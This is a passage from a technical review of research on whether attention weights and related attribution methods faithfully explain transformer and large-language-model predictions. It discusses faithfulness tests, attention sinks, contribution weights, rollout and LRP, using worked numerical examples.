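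No method was clearly best on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average for both models, but that result looks fragile. Without one dataset of yes-or-no questions, even plain attention from the last layer would have had a higher average for one model. For the other model, the lead was 0.520 to 0.517.

In the sentiment task for which Huang and Chan plotted the full results, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when more than half the words were kept. They can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods ranked the wrong words highest. Their correction also doesn't solve the earlier problem, since a text with zeros in place of some words is still unlike ordinary text.

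### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check explanations against known reasons by building a model whose reasons they already know. Pruthi and colleagues did this by labelling biographies according to their pronouns. Bastings and colleagues generalized the procedure. They inserted tokens that were absent from the original data into copies of some texts, and let those tokens determine the labels. In the simplest version, "#0" meant label 0 and "#1" meant label 1. In a harder version, both tokens appeared in the text, and the first one determined the label. The added texts made each dataset 20% larger.

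Two checks confirm that a model uses the planted tokens. On new texts where only these tokens predicted the label, the BERT and recurrent models labeled at least 99.7% correctly. Models trained on the original data labeled 50% correctly, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. A faithful explanation method should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

Some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did badly even at finding simple shortcuts, and small choices in the calculation could make a large difference. One method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Madsen and colleagues summarise the study as showing that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

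Planted tokens imitate a real problem. Earlier studies found that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". If a method can't find a planted shortcut of this kind, a developer has good reason not to use it to look for real ones. Success is weaker evidence that a method works, because an invented token that decides the label by itself is much easier to find than a bias spread over many ordinary words.

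Researchers can also use a known answer to test the metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed measuring how often a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied this measure to explanations written in sentences. They gave one copy of a language model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked if she is a singer, but for different reasons, so "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but not of the second's.

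Zaman and Srivastava tested seven faithfulness metrics on two small language models and four tasks. Random guessing would pick the faithful explanation half the time, and no metric beat this on every task with both models. One metric, which replaces the model's reasoning text with dots, was correct 82% of the time on fact-checking with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma. The most reliable metric, which rewords the reasoning, did significantly better than chance in five of the eight combinations of model and task. No metric did significantly better than chance on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

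Two metrics scored close to zero, but those scores overstate how poor the metrics are. Their outputs are so coarse that the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava modified four other metrics to measure the size of a change instead of producing a yes-or-no result, and all four improved on every task.

The answer key is also imperfect. In the main experiments, the researchers inserted the false facts through the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. To check that an edit had worked, they tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies about capital cities. The results on analogies, including the study's highest score of 0.939, are therefore hard to interpret. Even so, an explanation's score on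 one of these metrics is weak evidence of whether it is faithful. Metrics made for reasoning text have further problems.

### What counts as an input when a model writes text?

A classifier gives one output for one input, but a language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that importance scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question they are meant to answer.

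Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When it predicts "noir", its inputs include both the English sentence and the French words it has already produced. "Le chien est" makes an adjective likely, and "black" determines which adjective. Whether an explanation should give "Le chien est" any credit for the prediction depends on what the user wants to know.

Nguyen measured the difference on 120 short factual questions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. When he scored all the text, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total importance and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such scores that the question hardly mattered. When he held the model's earlier tokens fixed and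 scored only the prompt, close to half of the five most important prompt tokens changed.

If a summary contains an invented fact, a map may attribute it mostly to the words the model wrote just before it. Because of this mistake, an engineer might adjust how the model generates text and overlook a misleading sentence in the source document. But holding the earlier words fixed ignores any influence that the document had through those words.

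A fair test of attribution scores has to match the question the scores are meant to answer. To test scores for the prompt, for instance, a researcher should delete parts of the prompt, keep the generated text fixed, and measure how much less likely it becomes. Letting the model write a new answer would test something else. Nguyen doesn't say which question is right in general, so anyone who offers an attribution map as evidence about a generated answer needs to state which question it addresses.

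He also found that explanations need testing even when the method comes with a mathematical guarantee. In theory, Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on a blank one. In this model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, the scores were often far from that total. Yet for 91% of the tokens he tested, deleting tokens in the order of their scores affected the output more than deleting them in a random order.

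### What each test can show

| Test | What it assumes | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human highlights | People know what the model relied on | The explanation is plausible | The explanation is implausible, but may be faithful |
| Two models with the same outputs | Same outputs mean same reasoning | The method treats these models alike | The method is unfaithful, or the models reason differently |
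| Nearly identical inputs | Similar decisions have similar reasons | The explanations are stable | The explanations are unstable, or the reasons really changed |
| Comprehensiveness | The model treats a gap as missing information | The output depends on these words, or the gap confused the model | The words didn't matter, or other words repeat their content |
| Sufficiency | The model can handle fragments of text | These words are enough for the output | The model needs other words, or the fragment confused it |
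| Remove and retrain | The new model uses the same features as the old one | These features hold information about the label that the rest can't replace | The features are uninformative, or others duplicate them |
| Masking in a model trained for it | Training has made gaps familiar | This model depends on these words more than on random ones | The ranking is no better than random for this model |
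| Agreement between attribution methods | The comparison method is faithful and measures the same thing | The rankings are similar | The methods measure different things, or at least one is wrong |
| Soft perturbation with equal retention | Zeros act as missing information | The scores pick out influential words better than chance | The scores do no better than chance at that share of words |
| Planted shortcut | The model relies on the planted tokens | The method can find this kind of shortcut in this model | The method misses even a known, simple reason |
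| Edited facts, to test a metric | The edit changed the model's reasons | The metric can tell true from false explanations in this setting | The metric can't do so, or the edit didn't work |

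## What do attention weights leave out in large language models?

An attention head in a transformer multiplies each position's value vector by a weight and adds up the results. An attention map shows the weights but not the length or direction of the value vectors, so it can't show how much each position added to the sum. It also doesn't show whether very different weights would have given the same sum. Both gaps matter more in large language models than in the small classifiers from 2019, because the texts are longer and a single token often takes most of the attention while adding little to the sum.

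### Different weights, identical output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention maps, and those they found still changed the output slightly. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that for long texts, a transformer head generally has infinitely many alternative maps that don't change its output at all.

Suppose each value vector is a single number, and the vectors at three positions are 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give an output of 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) also give 1.0, although the middle position has the smallest weight in the first set and the largest in the second. Any weights of the form (w, 1 − 2w, w), with w between 0 and 0.5, give the same output.

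An attention map over n positions has n weights, which must sum to 1. If each value vector contains d numbers (the head dimension), a different set of weights gives the same output only if it produces the same weighted total for each of those d numbers. That makes d + 1 equations for n unknowns, so when n is larger than d + 1, the weights can change without changing the head's output.

To put this more formally, write the weights as a row vector a, and stack the vectors that the head adds up as the rows of a matrix T, so that the output is aT. Let ã be a set of changes to the weights that sums to zero and satisfies ãT = 0. Then

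(a + ã)T = aT + ãT = aT

When an attention head of dimension d reads a text of n tokens, the changes ã that preserve both the sum of a set of attention weights a and the head's output form a space of at least n − d − 1 dimensions. Softmax weights are always above zero, so if the changes are small enough, no weight becomes negative and a + ã is a valid attention map. Because the head's output is exactly the same, so is everything the model computes from it, including the final answer. BERT has a head dimension of 64, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent ways to change each set of weights.

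The proof doesn't guarantee that any of the alternative maps differs much from the original. A weight close to zero can't fall much further, which limits any change that would lower it. If one position has all the attention, there may be no alternative. Large language models often put most of their attention on one token and leave tiny weights for the rest, so their weights may have less freedom to vary in practice than the count suggests.

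Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that the proof covers only the second half of what a head does. In the first half, the head computes a table of scores from queries and keys. The rank of this table (the number of rows that aren't combinations of other rows) can't exceed the length of the key vectors, which was 64 in their model. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 alternatives per review using Brunner and colleagues' method. Every one needed a table of higher rank than the head could produce.

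This narrows the original result but doesn't overturn it. The alternatives were random, so the head may be able to produce others, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights can still be non-unique. In the three-position example, the head can produce both maps. With keys of 1, 0 and 1, a query of 0.69 gives the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and a query of −2.08 gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

They also showed that a different design can make the weights unique for longer texts. In a small film-review classifier, they lengthened the value vectors to 512 numbers, so that even a long review had fewer positions than each vector had numbers. The weights were then unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With the usual key length, this design was 87.7% accurate, compared with 80.3% for the standard design, so making the weights unique did not reduce accuracy in this classifier.

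Like Jain and Wallace's alternative maps, the theorem shows only that the output didn't require the original weights. The model still computed one particular map from its queries and keys. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both produce an output of 1.0, but by different computations. The third position contributes 0.8 of that total under the first set of weights, while the second position contributes 0.8 under the other.

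### Subtracting the weights that cancel out

Brunner and colleagues proposed a corrected map, which they call effective attention. They split each set of weights into two perpendicular parts. One part gives zero when multiplied by T, so it doesn't affect the output. The other is the effective attention. In the three-position example, both maps have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. These numbers are not proportions, because they sum to 0.6 and in other cases can be negative or greater than 1.

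Effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, a threshold set by BERT's head dimension of 64. Beyond that, the correlation between the two fell as texts grew to 128 tokens, the longest tested.

The correction changes what a person would conclude from an attention map. BERT's input has a marker at the start of the text and a separator after each passage, and many heads attend heavily to the separator. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) compared ordinary and effective attention maps on five language tasks. It counted maps dominated by vertical stripes, which appear when nearly every position attends to the same token, usually one of these markers. On a question-answering task, the estimated share of such maps fell from 27.9% with ordinary attention to 5.1% with effective attention. On sentiment classification,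 it fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. The separator lost its prominence on all but one task, while the start marker kept its share.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, propose a corrected map, "efficient attention", whose weights still sum to 1. It subtracts only the part of the original weights that sums to zero and has no effect on the head's output. For both maps in the example, it gives each position a weight of one third. They argue that having a unique map restores attention's explanatory role, because different efficient maps produce different head outputs.

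Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, but this is false. With value vectors of 0, 1 and 2 and attention weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the efficient weights are about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Their experiments used classifiers with a single attention layer, so they don't show how the method works in a large language model.

Effective attention and efficient attention both address the objection that attention weights are not unique by choosing one set of weights from all those that give the same output. The chosen set is usually not the one the model computed. In the example, effective attention is the same whether the head took most of its output from the second position or the third. Efficient attention gives a third of the weight to the first position, even though that position's value vector is zero and adds nothing to the output.

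### Weight times length

In one of Pruthi and colleagues' altered models, long vectors made up for small attention weights. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, where f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix transforms it. By this measure, the contributions in the example are 0, 0.2 and 0.8 with the first map and 0, 0.8 and 0.2 with the second, so the two maps differ as they should.

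Kobayashi et al. (2020) measured the lengths of the vectors that attention weights multiply in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Two words could have equal attention weights in that head even though one contributed about 13 times as much as the other.

The variation was also systematic. The more attention a separator marker received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker at the start, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for other tokens. The markers and punctuation therefore contributed little despite their large weights. Earlier researchers had suspected that BERT's heads attend to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect, and the short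 vectors could be how this works.

BERT seems to use vector length to reduce the influence of common words too. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but their attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06), so an attention map would not show this effect. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that weighted lengths gave more accurate word alignments than weights alone in a German–English translation system, the kind of task where attention maps first looked like explanations.

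The two ways of correcting BERT's attention maps disagree about the marker at the start of the text. The marker contributes little by Kobayashi and colleagues' measure but remains prominent in effective attention. The results can differ because Kobayashi and colleagues measure the size of each contribution, while effective attention removes weights that cancel out across positions. The choice of a better measure to replace raw attention therefore affects the conclusion.

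### Why the first token gets so much attention

In models that generate text, the first token plays much the same role as BERT's separator. Researchers call it an attention sink, a position that receives very high attention while adding little content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks and reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Image models also have sinks, usually on patches of empty background.

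Suppose an attention sink has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, while a word has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. The sink adds a vector of length 0.08, and the word adds one of length 0.4. An attention map would show the sink four times as dark as the word, although the word contributes five times as much.

These numbers are plausible. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured value vectors in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The sink's vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary one in the same head.

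The most widely discussed explanation of sinks is that softmax weights have to sum to 1. A head that usually attends to the subject of a verb, for example, must still put its attention somewhere when there is no verb. Putting it on a token with a very short vector barely changes the rest of the computation. The first token works well for this because every later position can attend to it.

Other explanations give sinks a more active role. Sinks may act as a bias term, a nearly constant vector that the head adds at every position. Attention to the sink may also limit how much the other tokens mix with one another as they pass through dozens of layers. These explanations are largely compatible, and sinks may serve different functions in different heads.

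When a sink takes up 80% of the colour on a map, the differences among the other words are hard to see, so people may be tempted to leave the sink out and rescale the rest. In the example, this would give the word a weight of 1.0 and hide the fact that only a fifth of the head's attention went to the text. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how evenly attention is spread in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Their figures correspond to an even spread over about 3 tokens with the first token included, and about 14 without it. The same head can therefore look focused or diffuse depending on whether the map includes the first token.

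### Adding direction

Length is still not enough, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define the contribution weight of position j to the output at position i as

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

Here α is the attention weight, v is the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, and o is the combined output of all the heads in the layer. The cosine is 1 if v points the same way as o, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions sum to 1 over all positions and heads.

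If the sink that adds 0.08 and the word that adds 0.4 make up the whole output, their contributions depend on the directions of their vectors. When the vectors point the same way, the output has a length of 0.48 and the contributions, as fractions of that length, are 0.17 for the sink and 0.83 for the word. When they point in opposite directions, the output has a length of 0.32 and the contributions are −0.25 for the sink and 1.25 for the word. The attention map and Kobayashi and colleagues' measure would be the same in both cases.

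In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but made up only 14.2% of the contribution. In the smallest LLaMA model tested, with about a billion parameters, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%. For later tokens, attention alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution weights. Multiplying attention by vector length raised this to 58%, while multiplying it by the cosine raised it to 83%, so direction seems to matter more than length. These percentages only show how the parts of the formula relate to the whole. They don't show whether contribution weights are faithful to what the model does.

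To test that, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency in Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked the tokens in each head by their average score over all later positions, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. They compared four rankings:

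| Ranking | What it takes into account |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | Weight |
| Value-weighted attention | Weight and vector length |
| The same, divided by output length | Weight and length relative to the layer's output |
| Contribution weight (absolute value) | Weight, relative length and direction |

On maths word problems, contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate, and raw attention generally did worst. Adding each factor improved the results, and direction improved them most. The order was broadly the same on educational web pages, although raw attention briefly broke the pattern in DeepSeek-7B. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy for longer on several question-answering and language tasks, as the lowest-ranked tokens were removed, if the tokens were ranked by contribution weights.

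This is good evidence that raw attention is a poor guide to which words matter in current types of model, but two features of the test favour the new measure. Contribution weights measure each vector's share of the output, and the test deletes those same vectors, much as LIME has an advantage in tests that delete words. The main experiments also protected sinks from removal, because Cunningham and Muça Cirone wanted to measure the influence of meaningful tokens.

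When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed attention sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They treat this as a failure of attention because it ranked meaningless tokens as the most critical. But a large effect from deletion normally counts in a ranking's favour on the comprehensiveness metric, and raw attention had found tokens that the models evidently could not work without. Contribution weights are still better at finding words whose content matters, which is what most people want from an explanation.

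The models depend on sinks, which is a problem for the view that sinks are mere dumping grounds. In another experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the sink's value vector to zero without changing the attention weights. The model's predictions became steadily worse, though they should have changed little if the vector were irrelevant.

They think the reason is the direction of the sink's vector. In their measurements, it pointed slightly against the other tokens' vectors, with a cosine of about −0.2, while those vectors pointed slightly towards one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found similar negative values in all five of their models. When a head has nothing to collect, it still gives small weights to dozens of words, and their weighted vectors would add up along their shared direction. The sink's vector subtracts from this unwanted sum.

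A head can therefore produce its smallest output when the sink has somewhat less than all the attention. If the words have a value of 2 and the sink has a value of −0.1, the two cancel when the sink's weight is about 0.95. At a weight of 1, the output would be −0.1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found this pattern in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The experiment shows that the sink's vector affects predictions, but their explanation that it cancels unwanted sums is still a hypothesis.

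### What lies outside every map

Even a perfect account of one head would cover a small part of the model. Leaving out the steps that rescale vectors, a transformer layer changes the vector x at each position as follows:

x′ = x + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_H

x″ = x′ + F(x′)

Each o is the output of one of the layer's H heads, and F is the feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately. An attention map describes how the model computed one of the o terms.

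Attention heads differ greatly in function and importance. Mudarisov and colleagues classified heads by which position most often contributed most to their output. In 6% to 17% of heads, depending on the model, this was the current token itself. In others it was the sink, or no position stood out. They also removed heads to see which ones the models could do without, and found that a single head in the first layer of Gemma-7B accounted for an extreme loss of performance. An average over all heads would hide that head's importance. Contribution weights allow comparisons between heads only within the same layer.

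Each position on an attention map stands for a mixture of words, as in a recurrent encoder. The column labelled "film" in layer 20 refers to a vector that has already taken in information from other words 19 times. Brunner and colleagues tested whether such a vector can still be matched to its word. They passed 408 short texts through BERT and trained a function to predict each original input vector from the corresponding vector in a given layer. They then checked whether the prediction was closer to the input vector of the right word than to that of any other word in the text.

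Most vectors remained identifiable, though less reliably in later layers. In a separate gradient-based analysis, the original word usually remained the largest single contributor to its vector, but its share fell steadily with depth. A label like "film" is therefore usually reasonable but incomplete.

The x in the first equation is the residual connection, which carries each position's vector forward whatever the heads do. Suppose the last word of a prompt is "not", and every head in one layer attends from that position only to the sink. The information in "not" still reaches the next layer, but none of that layer's attention maps would show it.

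The feed-forward layers may be an even larger omission. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". An attention map might show that the last position drew on "France", but the model also has to connect France with Paris. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* cites work by Meng and colleagues which found that GPT models store such facts mainly in feed-forward layers. If an error there had made the model answer "Lyon", the attention map could have been the same. Naim and Asher, who defend attention as an explanation, accept that a complete account must include the residual connection and the feed-forward layers.

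Methods that combine attention across layers or add gradients can cover more of the model's computation, but they involve more than reading the attention weights.

### Does more attention to useful words help?

If a word is useful because the model attends to it, then increasing that attention might improve the model's predictions. *Attention Degradation* tested this with function words (here, articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). Some researchers think these carry context forward through a sentence.

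In the language model OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions within 50 tokens of a word lowered the word's probability by 0.094 on average, compared with 0.063 for replacing the same number of content words. Adding commas at likely clause boundaries also hurt models' predictions much less than adding random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007 and the random words lowered it by 0.029, though the commas and the words were added in different places.

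The researchers then added a constant to the attention score of every function word before softmax, in all heads and layers. With the largest constant, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These increases are surprisingly small, since adding 2 to a score can multiply its weight by as much as 7.4.

| Model | Effect of more attention to function words |
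|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement at any distance |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5.0 percentage points, in only two runs |
| OPT-1.3B | Better by up to 2.8 points at short distances, worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones |

The paper concludes that function words help through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive. Adding a comma gives the model a new hidden state to use, while increasing attention only puts more weight on states that already exist.

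That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The models were small, the LLaMA results come from two runs each, and the researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens. The experiment also tested whether more attention is better, not whether the original attention mattered. If a model already had enough attention, adding more could fail to help even though the original attention was important. Applying the same constant to every head might also help some heads and disrupt others.

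In the paper's last experiment, each model read four made-up facts involving invented names and then had to rank the right name above the other three. With 80 tokens between the fact and the question, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention declined less with distance in OPT-1.3B, the model that did better, so the comparison is evidence against the paper's conclusion that this decline doesn't predict how well a model retrieves information.

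Another result from the same experiment supports the paper's case better. OPT-1.3B succeeded in only 36.0% of trials at a distance of 10 tokens, although its average attention at that distance was more than three times as high as at 80 tokens. However, the longer distances also put more space between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

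## Can attention be part of a faithful explanation?

Most people who read attention maps want to know which input words mattered most to an output. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone with that aim would use attention weights when researchers have designed other methods for that purpose. They have in mind a model developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a convincing one. Gradients and similar methods account for the entire path from a word to the output, while an attention weight describes one point along it.

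Convenience is a weak reason to use attention as an explanation. A normal run of the model already produces attention weights, but computing a gradient takes only one extra backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients that much could use them instead. They cite work by Ding and colleagues in which, even for translation, attribution methods matched words across languages better than attention did.

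This is a strong argument against raw attention weights, but it doesn't show that the alternatives work. Attribution methods often disagree with one another when applied to transformers, and some popular ones failed to find planted shortcuts. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular method, and they accept that a list of word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

They also distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, from saliency, which is how much the input contributed. Gradients measure sensitivity, and multiplying each gradient by its input measures saliency. In the earlier example, where the score is 10a + b with a at 0 and b at 5, this multiplication attributes the whole score to b.

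### What the alternatives add in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out how attention, gradients and LIME are related in a small transformer. It has a single attention layer and a linear output layer, with no residual connections or feed-forward layers. With one head, the model's score is

f = Σₜ αₜsₜ

where αₜ is the attention weight on word t and sₜ is its push (the score if that word had all the attention). The gradient of the score with respect to the word's input vector is then

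∇f = αₜW_vᵀW_ℓᵀ + (αₜ/√dₖ)(sₜ − f)W_kᵀq

Here W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, W_ℓ is the output layer, q is the query and dₖ is the dimension of the key vectors. The first term gives the word's effect on what the head copies, and the second gives its effect on where the head attends. For example, if a word's push is above the current score, more attention to that word raises the score.

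Both terms are multiplied by αₜ, which accounts for some of the correlation between attention and gradients in this model. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the correlation may not hold in deeper models. The formula also shows that such a correlation can prove little. Apart from αₜ, the first term is the same for every word. If we hold the attention weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, only that term remains, so ranking words by gradient size gives exactly the attention ranking. A word with a push of zero could therefore rank first in both while contributing nothing.

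Multiplying the fixed-weight gradient by the word's input vector gives αₜsₜ, the word's actual contribution to the score. LIME comes close to this too. For long texts without repeated words, its score for a word is approximately

1.5 × (αₜsₜ − αₕsₕ)

where h is the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. LIME therefore measures how much more the word contributes than the placeholder would, so the choice of placeholder affects the result.

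In one sentence that Lopardo and colleagues tested, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word. LIME and gradient-times-input instead showed that "questionable" counted against a positive classification. Attention weights can't show this because they are never negative.

### Tracing attention back through the layers

In a deeper model, a weight in the last layer falls on a vector that already mixes many words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing such weights back to the input. The first, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the layers together:

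Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Aₗ is the table of average attention weights in layer l. The identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, represents the residual connection.

Suppose a two-layer model processes "not good" and computes its output from the final vector at "good". In layer 1, "not" attends only to itself, and "good" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself. In layer 2, "good" gives 0.1 to "not" and 0.9 to itself. The last layer's attention weights suggest that "not" hardly matters.

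Averaging with the identity matrix changes the layer 1 weights at "good" to 0.4 and 0.6, and the layer 2 weights to 0.05 and 0.95. The weights at "not" stay at 1 and 0. Two paths lead back from the final vector to the input word "not":

- through "not" in layer 1: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- through "good" in layer 1: 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38

Rollout adds these to give "not" a score of 0.43, and "good" gets the remaining 0.57.

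The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and calculates the most that could flow from the final vector back to each word. The narrowest pipe limits each path, so "not" gets 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and "good" gets 0.6. These scores don't have to sum to 1. The computation needed grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model should rely on "key". They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder, measured the effect on the output, and calculated the rank correlation between these effects and the scores from raw attention and each method. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

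Raw attention from the first layer already scored 0.69, which makes this improvement less impressive than it looks. The improvement also nearly vanished in DistilBERT, a larger model that classified film-review sentences. There, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Both methods still leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also an assumption, since the real proportions depend on the vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a summary of how attention could spread information, not of what the hidden states contain.

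In models that generate text, later words can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods will therefore favour the start of the text unless researchers correct for this. Attention sinks probably make the bias worse. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and tested it on a question-answering dataset, where its average precision was 23.1. AtMan's own method, which suppresses tokens by changing the model's attention to them and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7.

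### Adding the output to the calculation

Rollout gives the same map whichever output someone asks about. If a photograph shows both a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) corrected this by weighting each layer according to its effect on the chosen class.

Their method first calculates how much a small change in each attention weight would change the score for that class. It multiplies this gradient by a relevance score, which it gets by tracing the class's score back through the network. It then sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads, adds the identity matrix, and multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does.

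Chefer and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier by masking from 10% to 90% of the pixels. If the method identifies relevant pixels well, masking the most relevant first should reduce accuracy quickly, giving a low average, while masking the least relevant first should leave accuracy high.

| Method | Accuracy, most relevant masked first (%) | Accuracy, least relevant masked first (%) |
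|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |

The researchers call their method's advantage large, but it beat rollout by only 3 points on one test and 1 point on the other. Their last-layer version did nearly as well as the full method, so most of the gain over raw attention comes from the gradients and relevance scores, as they acknowledge. Their method's maps also best matched human outlines of objects and, for film reviews, the words people had marked as evidence, but those comparisons measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

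The relevance scores in this method come from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the words. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP with rules for attention. When an attention weight multiplies a value vector, half of the relevance goes to each. The weight's share then passes back through softmax to the queries and keys, so a word can get credit for changing where a head attends.

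Unlike Chefer and colleagues' method, AttnLRP gives scores to feed-forward layers and individual neurons. Achtibat and colleagues report that, on models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, it was more faithful than the alternatives they tested and took roughly as much computation as one backward pass. They also used it to find neurons to manipulate. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", switching off one neuron and activating others changed the answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store", which is direct evidence that these neurons affect the answer.

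However, dividing relevance equally can give different explanations of the same function. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use the product of 2, 3 and 4 as an example. The result is 24 whichever two numbers you multiply first, but the relevance scores differ:

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
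| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by 24, so leave-one-out importance treats them equally.

You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with an older version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. For BERT on film reviews, the older version agreed more closely with leave-one-out importance. Holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could work better in earlier ones. However, AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete many features in order of importance.

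*Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers lose some relevance because they ignore how the model encodes word order. How much of an output to credit to the attention weights therefore still depends on the method's rules, and different rules do better on different tests.

### Learning which heads to use

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that removes parts of the input, measures the effect on the output, and learns which heads' attention weights predict that effect.

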